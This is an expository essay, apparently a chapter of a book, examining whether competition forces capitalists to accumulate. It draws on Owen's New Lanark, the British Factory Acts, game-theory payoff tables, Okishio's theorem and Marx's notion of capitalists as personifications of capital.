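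The researchers returned in 2017, about nine years after the experiment began, and reported the results in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had no time, but they were still clearly ahead of the control plants. The practices had spread to other plants in the same firms, but few had spread to other firms, although these were close by and in the same trade. Seventeen firms is a small sample, and Indian weaving had more protection than many industries. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that competition forces every owner to adopt a better method soon after it appears.

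### Markups and the dispute over monopoly

An owner can also ignore pressure if he can keep his price well above his costs. Economists measure this with the markup, which is the price divided by the cost of making one more unit. They rarely observe that cost directly, so De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated it from company accounts with the formula

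markup = θ × (sales ÷ spending on a variable input)

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of the input. If θ is 0.85 and a firm spends £70 on the input for every £100 of sales, its markup is about 1.21. If it spends £53, the markup is about 1.6.

For listed American firms, the average markup weighted by sales rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016, while the median hardly changed. Almost all the increase came from firms whose markups were already high and from their growing share of sales.

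Critics doubt that the rise was so large. Traina (2018), in *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?*, noted that firms now spend relatively more on marketing and management, which the original measure of variable inputs leaves out. When he included this spending, most of the increase disappeared. Bond, Hashemi, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic*, raised a more basic problem. Company accounts show revenue, not the quantity sold, so researchers risk estimating how revenue responds to the input instead of how output responds. For a firm that maximizes profit, the response of revenue equals the input's share of sales, so the formula gives a markup of 1 whatever the true markup is.

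An owner with a high markup may still have no money to spare, because the markup also has to cover research, software and head offices. De Loecker and his colleagues also reported that profits rose from about 1% of sales to about 8%. If that is right, some large firms have gained room to ignore pressure, but a typical firm has gained little or none.

Marxists had argued about this long before anyone made these estimates. In *Monopoly Capital*, Baran and Sweezy (1966) argued that a few giant corporations dominated the American economy and had largely stopped competing on price, because each knew that its rivals would match any cut and all of them would earn less. The corporations kept reducing their costs, because a firm with low costs had more to spend on advertising and new products and would do better if a price war broke out. Profits therefore tended to grow faster than the corporations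 could find profitable uses for them. On this account, competition still forces firms to cut costs but no longer forces them to invest everything they can.

Shaikh (2016), in *Capitalism*, answered that Baran and Sweezy had wrongly compared modern corporations with the textbook model of perfect competition. In that model, as Palermo explains, no firm is large enough to influence the price, so any corporation that sets its own prices looks like a partial monopolist. Marx never described competition in that way. In what Shaikh calls "real competition", firms set prices and use them as weapons, and large size helps a firm undercut others. Since some firms have older plant than others, he expects returns to equalize only on new investment that uses the best methods generally available. In American data, he found that returns on new investment in different industries repeatedly crossed, while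 average profit rates could differ for decades.

The wide productivity gaps within industries fit Shaikh's picture quite well. His argument also protects Marx's theory from the charge that large firms and unequal profits disprove it. But if real competition is compatible with profit rates that differ for decades, it leaves the owners of the more profitable firms with plenty of discretion. Baran and Sweezy's account also has some support, at least for their time. American car and steel companies avoided price wars through much of the 1950s and 1960s, and had about a generation of slack before they lost a large part of their market to foreign producers.

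### Robert Owen at New Lanark

Robert Owen, a Welsh manufacturer who became one of the first British socialists, openly wanted something other than the highest possible profit. In 1799 he and his partners bought the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland for £60,000, and he managed them for about a quarter of a century. He stopped taking on children under ten, opened schools and shortened the working day, which he told a parliamentary committee in 1816 was ten and three-quarter hours. Engels wrote that Owen's competitors worked their people for thirteen or fourteen hours a day. When an American embargo cut off the supply of cotton, Owen stopped the machines for four months and kept paying wages.

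By Owen's account, the mills earned £160,000 between 1809 and 1813 after paying the partners 5% on their capital. The partnership had bought the business for £84,000, so this further return averaged nearly half the purchase price a year.

His partners still objected to what he spent on the workers, and in 1809 he bought them out with the help of new investors, who objected as well. In 1813 the new investors forced the mills to auction, apparently expecting to get them cheaply, but Owen outbid them at £114,100. His backers, who now included the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and the Quaker William Allen, agreed to accept a 5% return and let the rest of the profits go to the schools and the community. Owen later quarrelled with Allen too, over religion and the teaching of dancing, and gave up managing the mills in the 1820s.

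Competition from other mills never forced Owen to lengthen the working day. His partners came much closer to stopping him, although they were already earning far more than they needed to stay in business. This supports Marx's claim that people who advance money want as much of it back as they can get, but it also shows that an owner's partners may restrain him long before his rivals do.

Owen could afford his reforms partly because New Lanark was one of the largest mills in Britain, used cheap water power and sold yarn with a good reputation. Rested workers may also have produced more in an hour. It is hard to tell how much each factor contributed, and the most profitable years for which Owen gave figures seem to have come before he cut the working day to ten and three-quarter hours. His mill was also a single case, and it is famous partly because it succeeded.

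We can use Marx's figures for the new method to work out what a shorter day would cost an owner. Suppose the first owner to adopt it cuts the day from twelve hours to ten, still pays a wage of 5s., and output falls in proportion, from 24 articles per worker to 20. At 10d. each, these bring in 16s. 8d. After paying 10s. for means of production and the 5s. wage, the owner keeps 1s. 8d., which is less than the 3s. he would keep with a twelve-hour day but more than the 1s. he kept under the old method. Once all his rivals have adopted the new method and the price has fallen to 9d., the 20 articles bring in 15s. and he keeps nothing. An eleven-hour day would still leave him 6d. at that price.

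### How long an owner can hold out

An owner's slack is the part of his price left after he has paid his costs and the return his backers insist on. The pioneer with a ten-hour day has 1s. 8d. per worker to spend as he likes if he uses his own money, but less if he owes interest. Owen gained more freedom by finding investors who would accept 5% than any likely improvement in his machines could have given him.

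How long the slack lasts depends on its source. A lead in productivity may shrink by half within three years, as it often does in American plants, or last for nine, as it did in the Indian mills whose neighbours never copied them. A protected market can last for a generation and then disappear when foreign producers arrive. An owner who only breaks even can keep going until his machines wear out, but he has nothing to spend on other aims. One who loses an eleventh of his capital every month has less than a year to change his methods or find somebody to cover his losses.

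An owner with a generous profit margin can shorten the working day by an hour or two, build a school or take life more easily. But if he also spends the money he needs to replace his equipment, his costs will be higher than his rivals' when the next production method arrives. Marx's claim that competition compels accumulation is therefore much more accurate for an owner with average costs and impatient creditors than for one with low costs and his own money, who may be able to disregard the pressure for most of his working life.

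## Results that capitalists would jointly avoid, and laws that restrain them

If every owner in a trade acts to protect himself from the others, all of them may end up worse off. Marx described two cases. In one, employers work people so hard that they damage the labour force they all depend on. In the other, each firm installs machinery to raise its own profit, and the general rate of profit falls.

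### Overwork and the supply of workers

Marx argued that overwork shortens workers' lives, just as running a machine day and night wears it out sooner and forces its owner to buy another. Families must then raise and train replacements more often, which raises the value of labour-power. He concluded that "the interest of capital itself" seems to point towards a normal working day.

An employer who hires by the week does not pay to replace a worn-out worker. If long hours end a spinner's working life after 15 years instead of 30, the trade as a whole needs twice as many recruits, but the mill that wore him out pays the next man the same wage. Marx quoted the economist J. E. Cairnes on slave-owners, who lost capital whenever a slave died but still found it profitable to work people to death where traders could supply more.

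English mills got their replacement workers from the countryside and Ireland. In 1834, cotton manufacturers asked the Poor Law Commissioners to send them the "surplus-population" of the farming districts, and agents shipped people to Manchester ticketed like bales of goods. When the mills ran short again in 1860, the agents searched Dorset and Wiltshire and found nobody to send.

Marx compared employers to investors in a stock swindle, who all know a crash is coming and hope it will fall on somebody else. He added that none of this depends on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist". An employer who shortened the day would bear the whole cost, while every employer in the district would share the benefit of a healthier workforce.

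Employers may not have to offer better terms as healthy workers become scarce, so the problem may not correct itself. Ertürk (2019) gives one reason in *Class Agency under Conditions of Self-Enforcement*. When wages fall below what a family needs, its members work more, and the extra labour keeps wages down. Moos (2017), in *The Political Economy of State Regulation*, adds that the wage bargain left out the unpaid work of the household. Long factory hours, especially for women, took time that families needed to care for themselves and their children, and no employer had to pay for that loss.

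### The potters' petition

Marx supported his claim about good and ill will with a footnote on the Staffordshire potteries. Early in 1863, 26 firms with large works there, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for "some legislative enactment". They deplored the evils of child labour in their trade but said they could not prevent them by "any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". In Marx's summary, the firms explain that competition stopped each of them from limiting children's hours on its own, but the words he quotes from the petition do not include this explanation. Parliament soon brought the whole earthenware trade under the Factory Acts.

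In a later edition, Marx added a case from Blackburn, where mill owners had agreed to work short time until November 1871 because cotton had become expensive. The richer firms, which both spun and wove, took advantage of the lower output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for it.

The table shows the potters' position, using invented figures that follow the same order as the payoffs in Ertürk's model. Suppose two firms each make £10 a week when both keep short hours. A firm that switches to long hours gains £1 from extra output and takes £3 from its rival by undercutting it. The switch also damages the health of the workers they share, which costs each firm £2. The first amount in each cell is the firm's own profit and the second is its rival's.

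| | Rival keeps short hours | Rival works long hours |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps short hours | £10, £10 | £5, £12 |
| Firm works long hours | £12, £5 | £7, £7 |

Each firm makes £2 more by working long hours, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore do so, and each makes £7 when it could have made £10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep short hours does not help, because a firm that believes its rival's promise makes £12 by breaking its own. A fine of more than £2 for working long hours would solve the problem if it were sure to be imposed, and both firms would be better off.

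Now suppose the fine is £3 but the authorities are weak. They always catch a firm that breaks the rule alone, but if both firms break it, they catch each only one time in three. A firm that breaks the rule alone makes £9, less than the £10 it would make by complying. If both break it, each makes £6 on average, more than the £5 it would make by complying alone. Each firm therefore wants to do whatever the other does. In this situation, called an assurance game, a credible promise to comply is enough to secure compliance, because a firm that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat. Ertürk uses a version with many firms to explain how badly enforced laws could take hold. Once enough firms complied, complying became more profitable for the rest too, and the number of complying firms needed fell as punishment became more likely.

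John Stuart Mill described such a situation in 1832, in a passage that Ertürk quotes. Mill wrote of rules that would benefit everybody, but that no individual has an interest in following "unless he has some assurance that others will do so too". The potters seem to have thought they needed more than assurance. Another possible explanation for their petition is that the 26 firms trusted each other but doubted that the rest of the trade would join them.

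Factory owners would face no dilemma if shorter hours were as profitable as long ones. In The Peel Web's *A Wise Factory Owner*, a mill owner who had cut the working day from twelve hours to eleven reports producing as much yarn and cloth as before, at as low a cost, and plans to cut it further to ten and a half. If his experience was typical, owners who kept long hours were making a mistake, like the Indian mill owners who neglected their machines.

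For the Ashworth brothers, who led the opposition to shorter hours, the effect on profit depended heavily on how far output fell. In *Accounting and social conflict*, Toms and Shepherd (2017) calculated from the brothers' ledgers that cutting the week from 69 hours to 60 would reduce profit by a quarter, from £2,712 to £2,032, if output fell in proportion. If people worked 15% faster in the shorter week, output would not fall. The Ashworths' own estimate was more pessimistic because they put their fixed costs at £4,872 a year, while the ledgers suggest about £2,500.

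### The Factory Acts

Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them. The 1833 Act covered cotton, wool, flax and silk mills and set up a factory inspectorate, which at first had four inspectors. The table gives the main daily limits in this Act and the ones that followed, excluding special rules for silk.

| Act | Children under 13 | Aged 13 to 18 | Women over 18 |
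|---|---|---|---|
| 1833 | 8 hours, none under 9 | 12 hours | No limit |
| 1844 | 6½ hours, none under 8 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 1847 | Unchanged | 11 hours, then 10 from May 1848 | 11 hours, then 10 from May 1848 |
| 1850 | Unchanged | 10½ hours, 7½ on Saturday | 10½ hours, 7½ on Saturday |

Marx gives the 1833 limit for children as eight hours a day, but the text of the Act on The Peel Web, a history site, allows up to nine hours in a day and 48 a week. The limit at first covered only children under 11, and it covered 12-year-olds from 1836. None of these Acts limited men's hours, but most mills could not run without women and children, so men's hours tended to fall too.

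For years, owners found ways around the law. The 1833 Act let a mill employ young people between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night, as long as none of them worked more than twelve hours. Owners moved workers in and out in relays, so an inspector who found a boy at his machine at eight in the evening could not tell how long he had been working. Owners who kept to the Act complained to Parliament about competition from those who broke it, as we would expect from the payoff table.

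Parliament banned relays in 1844, but they returned after the ten-hour limit took effect. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, brought ten prosecutions, and the magistrates supported him in only one. Many magistrates were mill owners themselves. One of them, a cotton spinner called Eskrigge, heard a case in Stockport against a man accused of using a relay scheme that Eskrigge had devised. He acquitted the man and then introduced the scheme in his own mill. In 1850, the Court of Exchequer ruled that the wording of the 1844 Act did not prevent relays.

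A compromise Act later that year gave employers an extra half-hour on weekdays. In return, women and young people could work only between six in the morning and six in the evening, with an hour and a half for meals, which everyone had to take at the same time. Inspectors no longer had to reconstruct each person's day, because anyone in these groups who was working after six in the evening was doing so illegally. Three years later, Parliament extended this rule to children.

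### Who wanted the Acts

The potters' petition suggests that employers wanted a law that would bind all of them equally. Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, argued that some employers wanted a law because it would hurt their rivals more than themselves. On his account, the owners of large steam-powered mills in the towns supported regulation to burden smaller, water-powered rural mills. Water mills lost time when the river was low or in flood, and had to make it up by running longer hours later. If the law prevented this, they would produce less, the price of yarn would rise, and the owners of steam mills would gain.

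The 1833 Act let water mills recover time lost through lack or excess of water, but only at three hours a week and within six months (*Labour of Children, etc., in Factories Act 1833*). A mill that lost a twelve-hour day to drought therefore needed four weeks to recover it. This concession was fairly small, so it does not undermine Marvel's argument.

The owners on each side of the debate fit Marvel's account less well. Samuel Greg's family firm at Quarry Bank, which ran on water and relied heavily on child apprentices, opposed regulation, as Marvel would predict. But Toms and Shepherd point out that other leading opponents, such as Holland Hoole, ran steam mills in Manchester. John Fielden, a mill owner who campaigned for the ten-hour day, lived in a district where power looms had put handloom weavers out of work and rioters had attacked machinery. He wanted to spread the work and make his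 competitors adopt the same hours.

Ertürk grants that Marvel has a valid point but objects that his approach leaves out the damage overwork did to the labour force. The two motives can also operate together. A steam-mill owner might want healthier workers and also be pleased that the law put a rival mill upstream at a disadvantage.

Marvel's account also seems to fit 1833 better than 1847. Fuchs (2013), in *Political Entrepreneurship, Institutional Innovation, and State Capacity*, attributes the ten-hour law to political campaigners and the coalitions they built. Marx likewise emphasized the workers' agitation and the anger of Tory landowners, who were glad to vote against the manufacturers after losing the fight over tariffs on imported corn. In Blackburn in 1871, the small employers wanted the law and the large ones had profited from its absence, the reverse of what Marvel found.

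### The falling rate of profit

Marx's other case is the falling rate of profit. *Capital Vol. III* argues that constant capital grows relative to variable capital as production develops. In Marx's theory only labour adds value, so the rate of profit falls if the rate of surplus value stays the same. The master spinner who put four-fifths of his £10,000 into cotton and machinery made £2,000 a year, or 20%. If he put in nine-tenths and his surplus still equalled his wage bill, he would make £1,000, or 10%.

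In chapter 15 of volume 3 of *Capital*, Marx explained why capitalists would bring about a fall in the rate of profit, even though he thought none would voluntarily adopt a method that lowered his own. The first to adopt a new method earns extra profit only until his rivals catch up, and then all of them are left with the larger outlay. Marx concluded that the rate of profit falls independently of the capitalist's will.

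A lower rate of profit would hurt capitalists as a group. In *Capital Vol. III Part III*, Marx wrote that it checks the formation of new independent capitals and threatens the development of production. He also listed influences that counteract the fall in the rate, including the employment of women and children, which lets capitalists draw surplus labour from the whole family. The Factory Acts restricted this employment, which on his theory helped keep the rate of profit up.

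### Okishio's theorem

In 1961, the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that innovation of this kind cannot lower the general rate of profit under certain assumptions:

1. Owners adopt a new method only if it lowers their costs at current prices and wages.
2. The real wage, meaning the goods a worker can buy, stays the same.
3. Competition then settles on new prices at which every industry earns the same rate of profit, and a good has the same price whether a firm buys it or sells it.
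4. Firms use up all their capital in each period, so there are no long-lived machines. Later economists relaxed this assumption.

The general rate rises if the innovation occurs in an industry that makes goods workers consume, or in one that directly or indirectly supplies such an industry. Otherwise it stays the same.

For example, in an economy that produces only corn, the old method takes 40 quarters of seed and ten workers to produce a harvest of 100 quarters. Each worker receives 4 quarters in advance. The new method takes 55 quarters of seed but only five workers.

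| | Seed | Wages | Total outlay | Profit | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, wage of 4 quarters | 40 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| New method, wage of 4 quarters | 55 | 20 | 75 | 25 | 33% |
| New method, wage of 6 quarters | 55 | 30 | 85 | 15 | 18% |

Farmers adopt the new method because it reduces their outlay from 80 quarters to 75. It uses far more seed per worker, as Marx expected, but the rate of profit rises to 33%. The rate of surplus value, which is profit divided by wages here, also rises, from 50% to 125%. Marx's conclusion requires that rate to stay at 50%, which happens only if the wage rises to 6 quarters, as in the last row. The rate of profit then falls to 18%. But at that wage the old method would require an outlay of 100 quarters and make no profit, so the higher wage caused the fall and the new method made it smaller.

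The theorem also bears on Marx's example in chapter 12 of volume 1. There the surplus starts at 1s. on an outlay of 11s. and ends at 1s. on 17s., so the rate of profit falls from 9% to 6%. This result depends on the price falling to 9d. while the money wage stays at 5s. If capital can earn 9% elsewhere, owners will stop expanding the trade before the price gets that low. If workers buy the article, employers can also pay a lower money wage for the same real wage once its price falls.

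### Replies to Okishio

Anwar Shaikh replied in the late 1970s that Okishio was wrong about how firms choose production methods. Shaikh argued that firms compete by cutting prices, so they choose the method with the lowest cost per piece. For example, a mill might tie up £1,000 of capital and make 1,000 pieces of cloth a year at a cost of 16s. each. At a price of £1, its profit is £200, or 20%. A more mechanized mill makes the same cloth for 15s. but ties up £1,500, so its profit is £250, or only 17%. In Okishio's account, the owner would not build the new mill because its rate of profit is lower. But if the price falls to 16s., the old mill makes no profit, while the new one still makes £50.

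Critics asked why anyone would build the new mill while cloth sells for £1. An owner has reason to build it if he expects a price war, because at any price below 18s. the new mill also earns the higher rate on its capital. If he expects prices to hold, he does better with the old mill. The owners are then in something like an assurance game, and would keep their 20% rate of profit if each trusted the others not to build. Shaikh's reply shows that the rate of profit can fall when owners expect a price war, but does not show that it must fall.

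Andrew Kliman, Alan Freeman and other members of the temporal single-system school reject the assumption that a good has the same price as an input and as an output. They argue that production takes time, and that a labour-saving innovation makes the product cheaper before the owner can sell it. Suppose corn costs £1 a quarter at the start, and each worker adds £6 of value whichever method he uses. With the new method and the old wage, a farmer spends £55 on seed and £20 on wages. His five workers add £30 to the £55 of seed, so his crop is worth £85, or 17s. a quarter. His profit is £10 on £75, or 13%.

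The choice between methods now has the same form as the potters' choice between short and long hours. If all farmers keep the old method, they earn 25%. A farmer who adopts the new one alone sells at the old price and earns 33%. If everyone adopts it, corn falls to 17s. and each earns 13%, while a farmer who keeps the old method at that price earns 6%. Each farmer does better by adopting the new method whatever the others do, but when all adopt it, they earn about half the original rate.

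But the low rate does not last unless innovation continues. In the following year, the farmers buy seed and pay wages at 17s. a quarter, and their rate rises to about 20%. If the method stays the same, the rate approaches Okishio's 33%. The two sides also measure profit differently, one in money and the other in corn. Counted in corn, the farmer turns 75 quarters into 100 even in the first year. The lower rate in money matters most if he has debts, since a farmer who borrowed the £75 at 15% owes £86 5s. and has a crop worth £85.

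Marx's claim about profit is therefore much less secure than his claim about the working day. Innovation can hurt owners who bought at old prices or with borrowed money, but Marx did not show that it must lower the general rate of profit in the long run. Most economists who accept Okishio's assumptions look to rising wages, weak demand or other causes to explain an actual fall.

### Statutes, unions and cartels

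The law on working hours did not ruin the mills. In Toms and Shepherd's samples of cotton firms, the average return on capital was 6.6% between 1836 and 1847 and 11.8% between 1849 and 1860. Trade was expanding, so the rise can't be attributed to the ten-hour law, but the figures are hard to reconcile with its opponents' warnings. Marx noted that employers who had fought the Acts later proudly compared their own trades with those that were still unregulated. Employers also continued to compete over costs. Once they could no longer lengthen the day, they ran their machines faster and gave each worker more of them to mind.

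Trade unions can restrain employers where the state is weak. Ertürk argues that mill owners who considered breaking the Factory Acts increasingly had to fear retaliation from organized workers, as well as a fine from a magistrate friendly to the owners. An owner who knew that his rivals faced the same threat could keep hours short with less risk of being undercut.

Workers first had to solve a similar problem among themselves. When Horner questioned men in 1848 who were working more than ten hours a day, most said they would prefer ten hours and lower wages, but that others would take their places if they refused the longer hours. A union needs enough members to make joining worthwhile, and it cannot easily protect an employer from competitors in places where workers are unorganized.

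Owners can also restrain each other through a cartel, which is an agreement among firms to limit output or keep up prices. Each member gains by secretly selling more than his share, so a cartel needs a way to detect and punish cheats. From 1897, German courts upheld cartel contracts, so a member could sue another who broke the agreement. English courts generally refused to enforce such contracts, and American law had prohibited them since 1890. Engels, in a note he added to volume 3, predicted that cartels would last only until the first downturn in trade.

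## Capitalists as personifications of capital

British mill owners disagreed about the length of the working day. The Ashworths opposed shorter hours, John Fielden campaigned for them, and Robert Owen introduced them in his own mill. Marx knew about such differences, but *Capital* is mostly about "the capitalist", a figure with no name, family or religion, whom he called capital "personified". He could mean that he was considering only a person's economic role, that the role limits what the person can do, or that it shapes what the person wants. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

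### Personification, bearer and character mask

In the 1867 preface, Marx wrote that he dealt with individuals "only in so far as they are the personifications of economic categories". He also called them bearers (*Träger*) of particular class relations and interests. A personification is a person whom Marx considers only as the occupant of a role. He leaves out, for example, that a mill owner may also be a father and a churchgoer. Marx said the remark was meant to prevent misunderstanding, and Schmieder takes this as a sign that he knew his approach might disturb readers.

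Marx begins Chapter 2 by observing that commodities cannot take themselves to market. They need owners, and he wrote that in exchange these owners exist for one another merely as representatives of their goods. He called the parts they play *Charaktermasken*, or character masks. Nate Holdren, in *character masks and whatnot*, compares these to the masks of old Italian comedy, which showed the audience which stock character an actor was playing. A man who sells cloth on Monday and buys yarn on Tuesday wears the seller's mask and then the buyer's. Marx also used the term for medieval lords and serfs, so he did not think character masks were unique to capitalism.

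Marx extended the idea to the workplace in the draft chapter "Results of the Direct Production Process" (also translated as "Results of the Immediate Process of Production"). In a passage quoted in Peglau's *People as puppets*, he writes that the capitalist carries out the functions of capital "with consciousness and will", and that the worker is likewise labour personified. Marx concluded that when the capitalist rules the worker, a thing rules a human being, because the capitalist's authority comes from the machines and materials he owns.

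English readers have had trouble seeing that Marx used the same few terms throughout.

| Passage | German | 1887 translation | 1976 translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preface | *Träger* (bearers) | embodiments | bearers |
| Chapter 2 | *Charaktermasken* (character masks) | characters who appear on the economic stage | characters who appear on the economic stage |
| Chapter 2 | *Träger* (bearers) | left out | bearers |

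In the German sentence from chapter 2, the masks are personifications of economic relations, and people face each other as the bearers of those relations. In English, the "characters" are the personifications, and a reader can easily mistake them for the people themselves. *The theatre of economic categories* notes that Ben Fowkes's 1976 translation also renders each of the other four uses of *Charaktermaske* in volume 1 differently, as "role", "dramatis personae", "economic character" and "social mask".

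*Träger* is ambiguous even in German. It can mean a person who wears a coat and remains distinct from it, or a beam that carries a building and is part of it. The French edition of the 1870s uses *supports* in the preface, which suggests the second reading, and the French philosopher Louis Althusser later built on that reading. *The theatre of economic categories* defends the first reading, because Marx put bearers and masks in the same sentence. It also cites his remark that economists cannot think of the means of production apart from their present character mask, just as a slave-owner cannot think of the worker apart from his being a slave, a comparison that makes sense only if a mask is distinct from whatever wears it.

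This is good evidence that Marx did not reduce people to their roles. But the metaphor does not show how much freedom the wearer has. Unlike an actor, who takes off his mask when the play ends, a mill owner has to keep his on for as long as he lives off the mill.

### Method, constraint and character

As a claim about method, personification means only that Marx leaves personal differences out of the theory. He compared his work to that of a physicist, who studies a process where it is most typical and least disturbed. Economists have no microscopes or chemical reagents, he wrote, so they must use abstraction. An owner's kindness is one of the disturbances he leaves out. In chapter 10 of *Capital*, Marx imagines a worker telling his employer that he may be a model citizen, and perhaps even a member of the society for preventing cruelty to animals, but that the thing he represents "has no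 heart in its breast". The worker's argument does not depend on whether this employer is kind. Reddleman, in *Vampires, Foetuses and Ventriloquism*, treats the speech as a confrontation between two types.

One generous capitalist is not evidence against Marx's method of treating capitalists as personifications of capital, just as one slowly falling feather is not evidence against the law of falling bodies. The method would be a poor one if firms' behavior depended mainly on who owned them. Holdren thinks it reasonable to treat people as examples of their roles when asking what persists over a hundred years of capitalism, but not when asking why events took an unexpected turn. Finding out what a particular owner did still requires evidence about that owner.

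The constraint claim is that an owner can do only certain things and remain a capitalist. Holdren draws attention to Marx's statement in chapter 23 that a man is a capitalist only as long as his money continues to function as capital. An owner who spends or loses his capital stops being a capitalist, even if he still thinks of himself as one. Holdren adds that the same man will behave differently as a capitalist when business is good than when he is trying to avoid bankruptcy.

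Testing this claim requires knowing what happens to owners who act differently from their rivals. Owen's long career at New Lanark and the wide differences in productivity between firms suggest that competition's limits on owners are often loose, though they are tight for an owner with average costs and impatient creditors.

Marx thought that the role of capitalist shapes a person's character by giving him certain desires. In chapter 4 he wrote of the capitalist that the expansion of value "becomes his subjective aim", and called him a "rational miser". Part of this passage only defines a capitalist, and a definition cannot show whether running a business makes anybody greedier. But in chapter 24 Marx claimed that the social mechanism causes the capitalist's passion for wealth.

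Evidence for this is hard to find, because people who already care a lot about money may be more likely to go into business. A good test would follow the same people before and after they took over a firm, or compare heirs who received a mill with siblings who did not. Marx made no such comparison. Peglau complains that Marx and Engels showed no interest in how character develops in childhood, although earlier writers such as Rousseau and Owen had thought about it a good deal. He also objects that Marx describes people as if they had no alternatives. This is a fair criticism of some of Marx's language about constraint and character, but it does not damage the method, because a theory can leave out psychology without denying that it exists.

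### The capitalist with two souls

In chapter 24, Marx admitted that real capitalists want more than profit. He drew on John Aikin's 1795 history of Manchester. The early manufacturers lived like misers. In the first part of the eighteenth century, one who served his guests a pint of foreign wine could expect all his neighbours to shake their heads at him. Nobody actually in business kept his own carriage until 1758, but by the end of the century manufacturers lived in some luxury. Marx wrote that as capitalism develops, the capitalist "ceases to be the mere incarnation of capital". He feels a conflict between accumulation and enjoyment, which Marx described using Faust's line about having two souls in his breast.

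Marx found the desire to accumulate strongest in beginners, and wrote that every capitalist upstart has to go through the miserly stage himself. This fits poorly with the claim that owning capital shapes people's character so that they want only to accumulate. If it did, the desire should be strongest in families that have owned capital longest.

Marx answered that some of this luxury is a business necessity. A visibly rich man can borrow more easily, so capitalists need a "conventional degree of prodigality". A spinner who needs to borrow £5,000 for a new mill may have a commercial reason to keep a carriage. But this explains only the spending needed to impress lenders. Marx also insisted, without real evidence, that greed and anxious calculation always lie behind the capitalist's extravagance.

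Marx was more convincing when he wrote that the owner's spending can grow along with his capital. Suppose the master spinner, who makes 20% a year on £10,000, spends half his profit and reinvests the rest. After ten years he has about £25,900, and his yearly spending has risen from £1,000 to about £2,600. A rival who started with the same capital and reinvested everything would have about £61,900. If an up-to-date mill costs £25,000, both can build one, and the spinner's spending has not hurt his position. If it costs £50,000, only the rival can. The claim that competition constrains capitalists is therefore compatible with their desire for enjoyment, because competition leaves an owner free to enjoy himself until the minimum capital rises above what he has saved.

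Marx's narrow description of the capitalist also mocked the economists of his time. He wrote that they saw the capitalist as "only a machine" for turning surplus value into more capital. Around 1820, Thomas Malthus had proposed that capitalists should specialize in accumulating and leave the spending to landlords, officials and clergy, but the capitalists, who had long lived well, objected.

### Four test cases

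Friedrich Engels was a capitalist who hated the work. In 1845, after a few days in his father's factory, he wrote to Marx that it was beastly to be a manufacturer and so to take sides actively against the workers. He returned in 1850 to Ermen & Engels, a Manchester cotton firm that his father partly owned, largely to support himself and Marx. He began as a clerk and was a partner from 1864 to 1869. He kept one address for his business acquaintances and another where he lived with Mary Burns, an Irish working-class woman, and after her death with her sister Lizzie. When he left the firm, he told Marx that he was a free man.

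Engels spent nearly twenty years in the cotton trade without coming to want accumulation for its own sake. This counts against any strong version of the claim about character, though he is an unusual case because he was already a communist when he started. The claims about method and constraint fit him much better. Customers bought his firm's thread on the same terms as anybody else's, and as one partner among several he could not have turned the mill into a model community like Robert Owen's New Lanark by himself.

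To the workers, a hired manager personifies capital even if he owns none, because he hires them and sets their hours. In chapter 27 of volume 3 of *Capital*, Marx described how joint-stock companies split the capitalist's role between shareholders, who own the business, and a manager, who runs it with their money. Elsewhere in the volume he remarked that an orchestra conductor need not own the instruments.

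Competition constrains a hired manager through the shareholders, who can dismiss him long before the firm is in danger of bankruptcy but can also fail to notice for years that he is running it badly. They often pay managers partly in bonuses or shares, presumably because they doubt that the job alone will make a manager care enough about profit. Managers also differ in ability. The Indian textile mills that had learned better practices from consultants often dropped those practices when a manager left.

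When a pension fund invests, it is hard to find anyone who resembles Marx's capitalist. The money provides for workers and pensioners, trustees decide how to invest it, and other people run the companies whose shares the fund buys. Through his pension, a worker may own a small part of the firm that is trying to cut his wages.

An English court case, *Cowan v Scargill*, shows how the role can control people who openly reject it. In the early 1980s, five of the ten trustees of the mineworkers' pension scheme came from the miners' union, including its socialist president, Arthur Scargill. These five refused to approve an investment plan unless it ruled out new investment abroad and in industries that competed with coal. In 1984 the judge ruled against them. He said trustees must put aside their own views and serve the best interests of the beneficiaries, which normally means their financial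 interests. He added that trustees might have to act dishonourably, though not illegally, if those interests required it. Trust law thus required the union trustees to invest much as a capitalist would, although they had not come to want the highest return and no rival fund had threatened to ruin them.

In a workers' cooperative, nobody has to act as a capitalist toward anyone else. Marx wrote in chapter 27 that cooperative factories overcome the opposition between capital and labour, though at first only by making the workers "their own capitalist". He also thought they were bound to reproduce the shortcomings of the system around them.

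His figures from chapter 12 of volume 1 suggest how far a cooperative can escape. Suppose it uses the old method and the price has fallen to 10d. Each member's 12 articles sell for 10s., and the means of production cost 6s. A capitalist paying a wage of 5s. would lose a shilling, but the members can stay in business by accepting 4s. each. With the new method and a price of 9d., a member working ten hours makes 20 articles, which sell for 15s. and use 10s. of means of production. The member takes home 5s., the same as the wage for twelve hours elsewhere. A capitalist who offered a ten-hour day for the same 5s. would keep nothing.

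The members can therefore choose a working day so short that a capitalist could not afford it for long. But this leaves them no savings for the next machine, so when they need one they must take lower pay, borrow, or sell shares to outsiders. The Rochdale Co-operative Manufacturing Society, which began in 1854, promised its workers a share of the profits and sold shares to outsiders as it expanded. In 1862 the shareholders voted to stop sharing profits with the workers.

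### How far the occupants are interchangeable

Two people are interchangeable in a role, with respect to some result, if replacing one with the other would not change that result. Ermen & Engels went on making thread after Engels left, and his departure can hardly have affected the price of thread in Manchester, so he was replaceable as a seller of thread. But another partner would not have used his share of the profits to support Marx. Engels paid for much of the work on *Capital*, and when he left the firm he arranged to give Marx £350 a year.

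If Owen had sold the New Lanark mill to an owner who wanted a thirteen-hour day, its spinners would have noticed quickly, but average hours in the British cotton industry would have changed little. Owners are generally most interchangeable when they have little slack and when we ask about a whole trade over many years. They are much less so when we ask about one firm, or about anything competition does not punish, such as how an owner votes.

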